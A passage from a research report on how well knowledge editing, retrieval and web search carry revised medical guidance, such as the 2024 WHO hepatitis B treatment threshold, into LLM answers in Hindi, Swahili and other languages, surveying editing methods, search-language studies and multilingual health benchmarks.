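The size of the gap also correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse an English edit did than an edit in the language of the question. These measurements come from edits made with ROME, an editing method that worked poorly on this model even in English, with a success rate of 51% on CounterFact.

Choosing the best layer separately for each of 82 facts still left the orthogonal part at 0.77 to 0.80. Three kinds of statistical model also did poorly at predicting the correction a language needs from the English correction. The best prediction explained less than 4% of the variation in German and about 1% in Hindi and Urdu. A developer therefore can't work out the Hindi edit from the English correction alone, though a method that also used Hindi text might do better.

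### What realigning the languages repaired

If the keys for a subject differ between languages, one possible solution is to make them more alike before editing. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 on matching facts in several languages, so that the same subject produced similar internal numbers in each. They then repeated the English edits on CounterFact. The results for ROME are:

| Language | α before | α after | Orthogonal part before | Orthogonal part after | Success before | Success after |
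|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 73% | 61% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 47% | 59% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 34% | 40% |

Realignment repaired the keys, and far more of the English correction reached the other languages. But the orthogonal part hardly changed, and success rose only in Urdu and Chinese. In Hindi, α rose well past the amount that would have helped (γ was only 0.26), an overshoot like the one in the two-number example. With AlphaEdit, success fell by about 6 points in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

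The extra training also lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 points in every language, with the largest drop in Urdu.

### Editing in every language

A fact can instead be edited separately in each language, but all the edits change the same weights, so a later one can undo an earlier one. Sun and colleagues' proposed method, LangEdit, edits one batch after another and restricts each new change so that keys edited earlier still return their new values.

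The LangEdit test covered 400 facts in each of six languages, 2,400 edits in all. On the edited facts, Llama 3 8B scored 31% before editing, 80.3% after AlphaEdit and 82.5% after LangEdit. It scored below 2% after ROME or MEMIT, which lack the protection used in the other two methods. AlphaEdit and LangEdit differed more in their side effects. The model's average on four language tests, such as question answering and recognising names, fell from 69 to 61 with AlphaEdit and to 66 with LangEdit. With Qwen 2.5 7B, both methods scored above 93% on the edits and neither lowered the average.

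In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues asked about edited facts in a related language in which they had not made the edit. Scores rose from about 31% to between 56 and 59%, roughly half the gain from editing in that language directly. The languages were French and Spanish in one group and English, German and Dutch in the other, so the result is weak evidence about English and Hindi.

They also tried editing only in English and using Google Translate to carry the new facts into the other languages. This scored 63%, well below LangEdit, but the average on the language tests was higher, at 76. For a language with good machine translation, that may be an acceptable tradeoff.

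Researchers can also apply edits in several languages at once. In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) computed a separate change to the weights for each of 12 languages, covering 700 facts per language, and compared ways of combining these changes. Their score averages accuracy on the edited questions, reworded questions, unrelated questions and questions that need one further step of reasoning.

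Simply adding the 12 changes together left the models scoring about zero. The most reliable method also adds the changes, but computes each one using the edited keys from all 12 languages, so that they interfere less. On Llama 3.1 8B with MEMIT it scored 60%, compared with 64% when each language had a separate model. Across two models and two editing methods, the best way of combining the changes always scored 4 to 10 points lower than editing in one language. Some languages lost more than the average. For Turkish on Qwen 2.5 7B with MEMIT, the score fell from 63% to 54%.

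Neither study included Hindi, Urdu or Swahili. The merging study's closest examples of languages with little training text were Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese. Both approaches also need a correct version of the new fact in every language, and such versions are scarce for revised guidelines.

### Giving the model the new fact as text

In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model to apply edits across languages. A typical training example contains a new fact in English and a question about it in Chinese, which the model has to answer in Chinese. Other examples pair a new fact with an unrelated question, whose answer should stay the same. A second round of training favours answers in the language of the question. After training, a developer makes an edit by placing the new fact in the model's input, without changing the weights.

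With this method, called X-KDE, English edits scored well on Llama 2 7B in languages where ROME had mostly failed:

| Language of the question | ROME | X-KDE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 100 |
| German | 61 | 87 |
| Chinese | 50 | 93 |
| Turkish | 46 | 91 |
| Thai | 35 | 90 |

X-KDE did worse on questions that depended on the new fact without asking for it directly. With edits in English and questions of this kind in Chinese, it scored 77 and ROME scored 52. The training lowered the model's results on two English common-sense tests by about 5 points and raised its results in Chinese. The 12 languages in this test do not include Hindi or Swahili.

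A developer with thousands of edits can't put them all in the model's input, so software has to select the relevant ones. Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (*Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, 2024) kept edits in a separate store and searched it for each question. They translated the edits into German, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, and asked questions that take several steps to answer. For example, if an edit changes a footballer's club, the question might be about the country where the footballer now plays.

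ROME and MEMIT, which change a model's weights, answered under 5% of these questions correctly on Llama 2 7B, averaged over the languages. The best method that stored the changed facts as text instead reached 13% on invented changes and 41% on real changes over time. These models are old, and current ones would probably reason better from the same text.

The language of the edit still mattered. Two simpler versions of the store scored about 10 to 12 points lower for edits in other languages than for edits in English. One of them answered correctly about 20% of the time when edits were in the Latin alphabet and 11% when they were in other scripts. Edits in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, did better than edits in Hindi, Russian or Chinese, although much less text exists in Swahili. In a sample of 30 questions, the same system got 63% right when the edits were in English and 33% when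 they were in Hindi, mostly because the search returned the wrong fact. When the store held edits in both languages, the search rarely returned the Hindi ones. Keeping a fact outside the weights avoids the mismatch between keys, but the search then has to match text across languages.

### From one changed answer to a revised guideline

Most of these tests change a single answer in a simple statement, such as where somebody worked. The new hepatitis B threshold is less simple because it applies only to people with raised ALT. The 2024 revision also changed which ages, degrees of scarring and other conditions qualify a patient, while leaving some rules as they were.

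ROME is poorly suited to such a change because it ties the correction to the subject of a sentence, and "hepatitis B" is the subject of both the revised rules and the unchanged ones. Editing the threshold could therefore also change the answer about which drug to start with. The usual check for unintended changes wouldn't catch this because it uses questions about unrelated facts. A medical test would need questions about related advice that is still correct.

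*MedREK* (2025), a study of medical editing, notes that a revised guideline often changes several connected facts at once, while most medical editing methods handle one at a time. Editing several facts together could make transfer between languages worse. When Verma and colleagues edited facts in batches with MEMIT, for Hindi and Urdu questions the corrections meant for other facts in the batch were 8 to 20 times as strong as the intended one, compared with 4 to 5 times for German.

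The most direct evidence on medical content comes from Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*. They took medical entrance exam questions that a model had answered wrongly and edited the right answers into the model, one at a time. They then asked it the same question again, a question that applied the fact to a new clinical case, and other questions it had previously answered correctly. The table shows results for four of the six editing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, for one of the two exams.

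| Method | Edited question | New clinical case | Earlier correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 47% | 42% | 71% |
| AlphaEdit | 44% | 31% | 87% |
| ROME | 33% | 30% | 62% |
| MEMIT | 28% | 25% | 65% |

Earlier reports gave success rates above 90% for edits to general facts, but here nearly every method scored below 50%. Even after edits with AlphaEdit, the least disruptive of the four, the model got 13% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. For a health chatbot, losing those correct answers could be worse than leaving one outdated answer in place.

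The exam questions test whether an edit can correct a mistake, which is not quite the same as replacing advice that used to be right. The experiment also didn't compare languages. But if an edit often fails on the question it targets, there is little change to carry over to other languages.

Chen and colleagues had the model write out the reasoning behind the right answer, based on a reference text, and used that reasoning as the content of the edit, which improved results by up to 11.3%. A longer text can include the conditions attached to a recommendation, but its effect in other languages is unknown. Among answers of at most 16 tokens, Verma and colleagues found no sign that longer ones reduce the mismatch between languages.

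The cancer study by Huang and colleagues uses training examples instead of a direct edit. They ask a model whether a current guideline recommendation is correct. If it answers no, they record the answer it gives instead and prompt it to explain the clinical difference between the two. The training questions then focus on that difference. The model's answer doesn't have to match an earlier guideline, so the method can correct general errors as well as superseded advice.

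A developer could run the same check separately in Hindi and Swahili. The model's answers might be consistent with the 2,000 IU/mL threshold in English but contradict it in Hindi. Corrections based only on the English answers would then omit the one Hindi speakers need.

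## What happens when the model can search or is given the new guideline

Many chatbots can search before they answer. If a chatbot retrieves WHO's 2024 guideline when someone asks about hepatitis B, the threshold it learned in training hardly matters. But a search in Hindi may return an old Hindi page instead, and models tend to follow documents in the language of the question. No published test seems to compare how chatbots with search handle revised medical advice in different languages.

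### GPT-4 with the 2024 hepatitis B guideline

Siepmann and colleagues questioned GPT-4 on 3 and 4 April 2024, less than a week after WHO published the revision, so the model could not have learned it in training. They wrote five cases in which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines give different advice, including a 14-year-old girl with significant fibrosis and a pregnant woman in an area without the relevant laboratory tests. They asked about each case once with no document and once with the whole 2024 guideline attached as a PDF.

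Seven physicians then judged whether each answer agreed with the 2024 guideline. About 18 of 35 judgements (51%) were favourable when GPT-4 answered without the document, and about 32 of 35 (91%) were favourable when it had the document. The physicians often disagreed with one another, so the 51% doesn't mean that half of GPT-4's unaided answers were current. Siepmann and colleagues say those answers mostly followed the 2015 guideline.

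The gain is large, but the task was about as easy as it could be. The questions were in English and named the guideline, and the researchers supplied only the right document. A chatbot that searches the web has to find that document itself and will usually find other pages too.

### Search tools and revised guidelines

Guan and colleagues tested this harder task, also in English. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can look up papers in medical archives. The models then answered the TempoMed-Bench questions, which include both a guideline's current advice and the older advice it replaced as options.

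| Model | Tools | Correct on the current guideline | Correct on the older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The changes range from −3.2 to +14.1 points, but the largest gain is on questions about what an older guideline said. On current advice, which matters more to patients, the range is −3.2 to +5.6. With 721 questions, a change of three points or less could be due to chance. The 5.6-point gain is probably real, and it cut GPT-5's error rate by more than a quarter, from 20.3% to 14.7%. (The scores without tools are higher than the closed-book scores for the same models, apparently because this comparison leaves out unusable answers and "I do not know".)

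Search had less room to improve answers here than the attached guideline did with GPT-4, because the models already gave the current answer to most of the questions. It could also cause errors, as in one case Guan and colleagues describe, where the model found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a general web search returned conflicting documents. They attribute the limited gains to such conflicts but don't report how often they happened.

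### Which language a chatbot searches in

OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the results and may then send more specific queries. It may also share the user's approximate location with search providers. The page warns that results can be outdated, but it doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses the language of its queries.

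The best available figures come from Peec AI, a company that sells analytics on AI search. *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* (Rudzki) analysed more than 20 million background searches that ChatGPT ran for over 10 million prompts. When the prompt was not in English, 43% of the searches still were. About 78% of these prompts led to at least one English search, ranging from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish. ChatGPT usually searched in the user's language first and added English later.

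Peec AI dates the data to February 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* notes that the prompts came from Peec AI's customers, not from ordinary users, and that the company did not disclose what topics the prompts covered. The figures may therefore be a poor guide to health questions, or to Hindi and Swahili.

Searching in English often helps a model find revised advice, since the new text may exist only in English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on general-knowledge questions, using English Wikipedia and the edition in the question's language. Translating the question into English before searching raised the chance of finding the right passage among the first 50 results from 13% to 24% for Arabic, from 22% to 28% for Thai,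 and from 22% to 26% for German.

Translation usually improved the answers as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 32 to 55 for Thai but only from 54 to 55 for German, and another model, Qwen3-235B, did worse in German. These scores count matching strings of characters, which are hard to compare between scripts, so the search results are clearer evidence. The test also heavily favours English, as does a guideline that exists only in English. English Wikipedia had the supporting passage for 73% of the questions, and none of the other six editions compared had it for more than 1.4%.

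Developers can also train a model to choose its search languages. The instructions for the search agents in *MARS* (2026) call the question's language a useful starting point and tell them to search Wikipedia editions in other languages when those may cover the subject better.

Some current models already switch readily between languages. For *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that depend on people, places or works whose names the team could find only in languages other than English and Chinese. Each question requires at least two such languages. Ten models with Google Search answered between 34% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 70% (Claude Opus 4.8) correctly. Only 5.8% of the errors the team could classify came from staying in the question's language or in English. More often, a model searched in only some of the necessary languages (37.8%) or in the wrong one (22.2%).

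The hepatitis B question is much easier, since one English search could find the current threshold. But the models in this test had up to six hours per question, and a chatbot that replies within seconds may search only once or twice.

### Sources that chatbots cite

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) checked which sources the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview cite in answers about mental health. In June and July 2026, they asked each product three questions, such as how doctors diagnose depression, in seven languages. Responses cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the other six languages.

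Google cited no sources in 30% of its Hindi responses. ChatGPT cited none in 33% of its responses in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of those in Japanese. Each percentage is based on 30 responses. The model may have answered from its training alone, in which case any lag from training remains in full, or the product may have searched without showing its sources.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked web addresses for markers, such as a national domain or a language code, that suggested a source suited the language of the question. They found them in 46% of citations for Spanish and 38% for Twi. The method misses local-language pages whose addresses lack these markers, so the true shares may be higher. The audit did not check whether the sources were up to date.

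A source in the right language can still come from the wrong country. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional search engines with four language models that could search, using questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries. When local users asked in their own language, domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the news sources from conventional search engines. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models. If health sources follow the same pattern, someone whose health ministry sets its own hepatitis B threshold might get the WHO's threshold instead.

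### Why models seem to favour both English and the user's language

After a search finds several pages, software ranks them and the model selects which to use. Some researchers report that these systems favour pages in the language of the question, and others report that they favour pages in English.

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, tested this with documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, so that nothing a model had learned in training could affect the result. The documents were divided equally among English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. When the team ranked them by similarity to a question, 68% of the top ten were in the question's language, compared with the roughly 20% expected if language made no difference.

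They then gave models pairs of documents that contradicted each other. In one pair, a planet was "full of minions" in one document and "full of wonders" in the other. When asked about a fact the documents disagreed on, models followed the document in the question's language in 35% of answers and the other document in 12%. The rest used both or neither. The preference almost disappeared (29% and 28%) when the question named both possibilities and asked the model to choose. If neither document was in the question's language, the models used English documents most often and Arabic and Hindi ones least. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, and newer ones may handle contradictions better.

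*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence that models favor English sources. The study used English questions and answers, with each answer sentence citing one English document. The researchers translated only the cited document and tested whether six open models still chose it as the source. On average, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points when the document was in Spanish, 18 in Bengali and 24 in Swahili. In another experiment, models sometimes cited an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant one in another language.

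In those experiments, however, the questions were also in English. When Ki and colleagues translated the questions too, the most common result was a preference for documents in the question's language. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English.

Park and colleagues offer a second explanation: search tools can appear to favour English simply because English has more documents and more of the right answers. After correcting for this statistically, they conclude that search tools fundamentally favour documents in the question's language. Their results are more mixed, because the tools favoured the question's language most for questions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese, but still favoured English most for questions in French, Italian and Spanish.

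Most of these findings would make sense if a system tends to choose a page in the user's language if one exists and an English page otherwise. English pages also have an advantage at the search stage, because chatbots often search in English and there are more English pages to find. When a recommendation has been revised, an old page in the user's language can therefore be worse than none, because without it the system would probably use an English page, which is more likely to be current.

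### Old advice that remains in the answer

A model can read the new guideline and still leave part of it out of its answer. Zeng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 recommendations that changed between two versions of a guideline. They gave each model the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, both labelled with the year, so the model only had to write an updated recommendation, not search for the evidence.

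GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, did best of the 14 models. It recognised 98.0% of the changes, meaning its answer moved in the right direction, and 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. But only 77.9% included every important part of the revision. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 87.4%, 74.0% and 50.7% on the same three measures.

Some omissions are harmless. Two physicians checked 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. GPT-5 scored the full benchmark and was slightly more lenient, rating 57.3% of those 300 answers complete compared with the physicians' 52.0%.

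ChronoEvo sorts the revisions into 12 kinds:

| Kind of revision | Number |
|---|---|
| New recommendation added | 541 |
| Diagnosis | 177 |
| Procedure | 164 |
| Dose or schedule | 152 |
| Strength or certainty of a recommendation | 149 |
| Threshold | 116 |
| More people eligible | 104 |
| Monitoring | 76 |
| Recommendation removed | 75 |
| Recommendation replaced | 73 |
| Fewer people eligible | 65 |
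| Other | 17 |

Zeng and colleagues report results by type of revision only for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It wrongly kept old advice in 5.9% of answers overall. The rate was highest for changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) and for revisions that widened (10.6%) or narrowed (9.2%) eligibility. It was only 3.0% for additions, where there is usually little old advice to keep. These differences remained after adjusting for the length and wording of the recommendations and the years between versions. After the adjustment, the model also kept old advice more often for changes to procedures than for additions.

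A plausible reason is that these revisions keep most of the old recommendation and change one condition, which is easy to miss. The hepatitis B revision expanded eligibility in several ways, so a model could give the 2,000 IU/mL threshold correctly and still say that treatment is only for adults.

Replacements had the lowest rate of complete answers. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of them but fully included only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% for removals. Each of these two kinds has only about 75 revisions, and the differences in completeness across all 12 kinds could be due to chance.

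Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence helped a little. The share of answers that kept old advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, while the share that included the whole revision barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

The published results don't separate answers by language, so they can't show whether Hindi answers contain more old advice than English ones. The test resembles a search that returns an old page and a new one, except that the test labels the old advice as earlier. A web page may have no date, or may show a recent date above old advice.

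### A Hindi question with an old page and a new one

Suppose a 36-year-old man with hepatitis B, a virus level of 3,000 IU/mL and raised ALT asks a chatbot in Hindi whether he needs treatment. An invented Hindi health page from 2019 gives the old threshold of 20,000, and an English page from 2024 gives the new one of 2,000. The answer depends on which pages reach the model:

| Language of the search | Page found | Likely answer |
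|---|---|---|
| No search | None | Depends on what the model learned in training |
| Hindi only | Old Hindi page | Do not treat yet (superseded) |
| English only | New English page | Treat (current) |
| Both | Both pages | Depends on which page the model follows |

Figures from the studies above give a rough idea of how the steps combine. Suppose the chatbot always searches in Hindi and adds an English search 78% of the time, as ChatGPT did for Peec AI's prompts. In the other 22% of cases, the model sees only the old page. When it sees both, suppose it follows the Hindi page 35% of the time and the English one 12%, as in the contradictory documents that Sharma and colleagues used. The total for the old answer is then:

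22% + 0.78 × 35% ≈ 49%

The model follows the new page in about 9% of cases (0.78 × 12%) and uses both pages or neither in the other 41% or so. Someone who asked the same question in English would probably see only the English page and get the current answer.

This isn't a forecast, because the first figure comes from prompts written by Peec AI's customers and the others come from older models reading invented documents. A current model would probably give weight to WHO's name and the later date. If it followed the new page whenever it saw both the old and new pages, the old answer would appear only in the 22% of cases without an English search. Answers would still differ between languages, but only because of the search.

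Search could even make the answer worse if the model would have given the 2,000 threshold in Hindi from memory, because reading the 2019 page might lead it to give the old threshold instead. Searching in English as well as Hindi would reduce this risk. The man could also ask whether the threshold is 2,000 or 20,000, since naming both possibilities nearly removed the language preference in the experiment with invented documents. But he would have to know both figures already.

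If the model reads only the English page, it still has to write its answer in Hindi. If it confused fibrosis with cirrhosis in doing so, it would give the 2015 rule while citing the 2024 guideline.

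## What comparisons of health answers across languages show

Recent commercial models answer medical exam questions almost as well in Swahili as in English. Many open models do much worse in Swahili and get most questions wrong in Zulu. Other researchers have compared health answers in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Turkish and found gaps ranging from large to none. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether revised advice reaches other languages, but almost all of them lack a way to distinguish outdated answers from other wrong ones.

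### From GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

Early chatbots' health answers differed widely between languages. In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, then used software to compare its answers with ones experts had prepared. On one set of questions, 3 English answers contradicted the experts' answers, compared with 5 in Spanish, 14 in Chinese and 47 in Hindi. A contradiction could be an old recommendation, a mistranslation or an invention, and the comparison did not distinguish between them.

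*HealMed* (2026) covers newer models and two African languages. It has the same 1,000 tasks in nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked and corrected every translation. All 14 models did the 600 tasks with fixed answers. Half of these are multiple-choice questions, and half are about how two medical statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The table shows how seven of the models did on the 300 multiple-choice questions, most of which come from medical exams. The first four models are commercial and the last three are open.

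| Model | Released | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 91% | 87% | 79% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | April 2025 | 83% | 66% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | September 2024 | 75% | 39% | 16% |

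Age alone doesn't explain the difference, since o4-mini and Qwen3 came out two weeks apart. Some of the failures also weren't due to gaps in medical knowledge. Qwen3 got only 5% of the Zulu questions right with its reasoning switched off. Guessing would have scored higher, so many of its replies probably contained no valid choice.

Across all 14 models and both kinds of fixed-answer task, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 in Zulu. Hindi was not among the nine languages, so the test doesn't show how far newer models have closed the gap that Jin and colleagues found.

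Only ten of the models wrote free answers to the other 400 questions, and GPT-5.5 scored these from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six languages with more text and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while all eight open models did worse in those three languages. GPT-5.5 flagged problems with medical terms in half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. Some of these problems could look like lag, as a mix-up of fibrosis and cirrhosis would. The scoring has categories for terminology, fluency and safety, but not for outdated advice.

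Correcting the translations changed multiple-choice and similar scores by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, with some scores rising and others falling. For the five commercial models, the gap between those three languages and the other six was 1.9 to 5.5 points. In a study that relies on machine translation, a gap of that size could come from the translations.

### True health claims in 21 languages

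The study with the most languages, *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025), relies on machine translation. It used GPT-4o-mini to translate 1,975 nutrition and health claims that UK or EU regulators had authorised. Seven models, the strongest of them GPT-4.1, judged whether the evidence supported each claim.

Average accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, but 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It was also relatively low in Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish. Garg and Fetzer translated the claims back into English and found them close to the originals, so they attribute most of the errors to the models rather than to translation.

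But every claim in this part of the study is true. A model that always answered "supported" would score 100%, and one that was more sceptical in Persian would score lower there even if it had learned the same facts in both languages. The test with invented outdated advice showed that this risk is real. The regulators' registers also list claims that they did not authorise, and including those would have distinguished knowledge from a habit of agreeing.

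A model might also reject a claim because it had learned an older scientific view. Garg and Fetzer did not separate recently authorised claims from older ones, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### A vaccine test in English, Spanish and Chinese

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese, though both gaps with English are less certain than they appear.

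The Spanish gap comes entirely from prompts that told models to reason step by step. Models did better in Spanish (90.3%) than in English (85.0%) when simply asked the question, and also when the prompt included examples. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy fell to 70.6% in Spanish but was 86.1% in English. The average Chinese gap shrinks from 6 points to 3 without Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 88% in English and 46% in Chinese.

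The questions also differed between languages. The team wrote the Spanish and Chinese questions from local health authorities' material instead of translating the English ones. Some of the English questions came from research questionnaires, and these were harder for models to answer correctly. The team's statistical analyses gave different results on how much language matters. One showed much lower odds of a correct answer in Spanish and Chinese, another showed no significant difference, and a third, which left out the questionnaire items, again showed a difference.

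The cleanest comparison uses 100 questions with the same content in all three languages. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well in each, with no significant difference between English and Chinese. Their results differed between languages on at most 7 of the 100 questions, mostly about safety and dosing. Health authorities revise dosing schedules, so a lag in picking up those revisions could explain some of the differences, but so could ordinary confusion over details.

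Chen and colleagues also sorted 150 wrong answers by type. Almost half were too general, and others gave the wrong interval between doses or the wrong age group, or missed a contraindication (a reason not to give the vaccine). One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over, who needed three. Such an error could come from an earlier schedule or from the schedule for younger children, but the team had no category for outdated answers and did not check old schedules.

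### Diagnosis and fasting advice, where gaps are small

Some comparisons find almost no gap between languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025) reports a test of 4,917 cases in ten languages. GPT-4o put the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9 to 20.6% in the other nine languages. Meditron3, a model with extra medical training, had the right disease among its first three suggestions in 20.9% of cases in English and in 19.9 to 24.0% in the others.

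The languages were all widely used, and included Czech, Japanese and Turkish. The researchers built each case from a standard list of symptoms that already had professional translations, so the models did not have to interpret a patient's own description. The diagnosis of a genetic disease in a fixed case is also seldom revised, so the test is a poor guide to how models handle revised treatment advice. *Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning* found more mixed results. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did worse in several languages with less available text, but they did not always do best in English.

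Treatment advice bears more directly on this report's question. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how people with diabetes should adjust their medicines while fasting. They put 23 cases to each chatbot in English and Arabic on 1 March 2026 and again two weeks later. A native speaker wrote the Arabic versions.

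The team judged that 76.8% of the English answers and 77.5% of the Arabic ones agreed fully with an international guideline on diabetes and Ramadan. Answers that contradicted the guideline or could cause harm were more common in Arabic (19 of 138) than in English (11 of 138). The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample this small could miss a real difference of that size. Gemini gave such answers more often in Arabic (17%, compared with 4% in English), while ChatGPT gave them more often in English (15%, compared with 11% in Arabic).

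Even when the question and language stayed the same, the accuracy score was the same on both dates in only 67% of cases. A difference between one Arabic answer and one English answer is therefore weak evidence of a language gap.

The study can't isolate lag for two reasons. An answer based on an earlier edition of the guideline would score zero, just as an invented one would. Gemini and Copilot could also search the web, so a current answer from either doesn't show that the model learned the advice in training.

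### Answers that disagree with each other or with Wikipedia

Other researchers look for differences between answers without deciding which is right. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models from the GPT-4o period the same questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They then used GPT-4o to split each answer into parts, such as the direct answer and the supporting evidence, and to compare the English parts with those in the other languages.

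The direct answers were inconsistent in 15 to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. The parts on guidelines and evidence, which are the most relevant to revised advice, were inconsistent in 38 to 78% of cases. In one example, the English answer described moderate coffee drinking as three or four cups a day and the Chinese answer as one or two.

Many of these inconsistencies are omissions rather than contradictions. An answer counted as inconsistent if it left out part of the English answer, and Turkish answers often left out guidelines and evidence. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with human judges on the German answers. When two answers conflict, the English one could be outdated, or both could be wrong.

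*Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*, a later study by several of the same researchers, tested three open models on about 2,900 health questions, asked in German, Italian, Turkish or Chinese and again in English. The team gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for agreement with a passage from the English Wikipedia and one for agreement with a passage from the other language's edition.

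Answers were usually closer to the English passage, even when the question wasn't in English. For Chinese questions, Llama 3.3's answers scored 28 when compared with English Wikipedia and 22 when compared with the Chinese edition. For German questions, they scored about 18 on both comparisons. Because the scoring software works best in English, the team first translated the non-English passages into English, which may have lowered their scores a little.

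The team based its questions only on facts that appeared in both editions, which leaves out the cases where lag between editions would be easiest to see. If the Turkish page gave an old treatment threshold and the English page gave a new one, for example, the team would not have written a question about the threshold.

When the team added a translated passage from Turkish Wikipedia to an English question, Llama's agreement with that passage rose from 17 to 79. A model that follows a supplied passage this closely would probably follow an outdated one too.

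### Dated events from 2015 to 2025

If AI answers in another language lag behind those in English, the gap should be widest for recent facts. Health tests rarely record when a fact became true, but *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), a test of news events, does. It has about 17,000 questions, drawn from news and other sources, on events between 2015 and April 2025 in 22 countries and worldwide. The researchers translated the questions about 16 countries into a national language, such as Hindi for India and Amharic for Ethiopia. Nine models answered them in April 2025.

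In 10 of the 16 countries, average accuracy in the national language was within 3 points of average accuracy in English. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. In most cases, the country mattered more than the language. Even in English, models did at least 20 points worse on events in 12 of the countries than on events in the United States.

Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, the period that includes the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4.1, whose training text runs to mid-2024, beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the whole test but by only 2 on events before 2023. Training cutoffs clearly affect accuracy on news, whereas accuracy on medical guidelines declined gradually.

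Almeida and colleagues chart accuracy by year for English and for the national languages, but they report the gap between the two only for all years combined, so their stated results don't establish whether the gap widens for recent events. The languages of most interest also have few questions. Amharic has only 18 for 2015 to 2017 and 75 for 2023 to 2025, compared with 76 and 277 for Hindi.

A comparison by year would also need to account for each model's training cutoff. Models can seldom answer questions about later events in any language, so the gap between languages would shrink for the newest events even if it had been growing until then. The years just before the cutoff would be the most informative.

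Even a widening gap would show only that models learn new facts later in some languages. Almeida and colleagues had a model write the questions and told it to avoid information that changes. The winner of a 2022 election is not a revised version of an earlier fact, so the test measures whether models lack facts, not whether they repeat outdated ones. Indian events may also get plenty of coverage in Hindi, whereas a new WHO guideline usually appears in English first.

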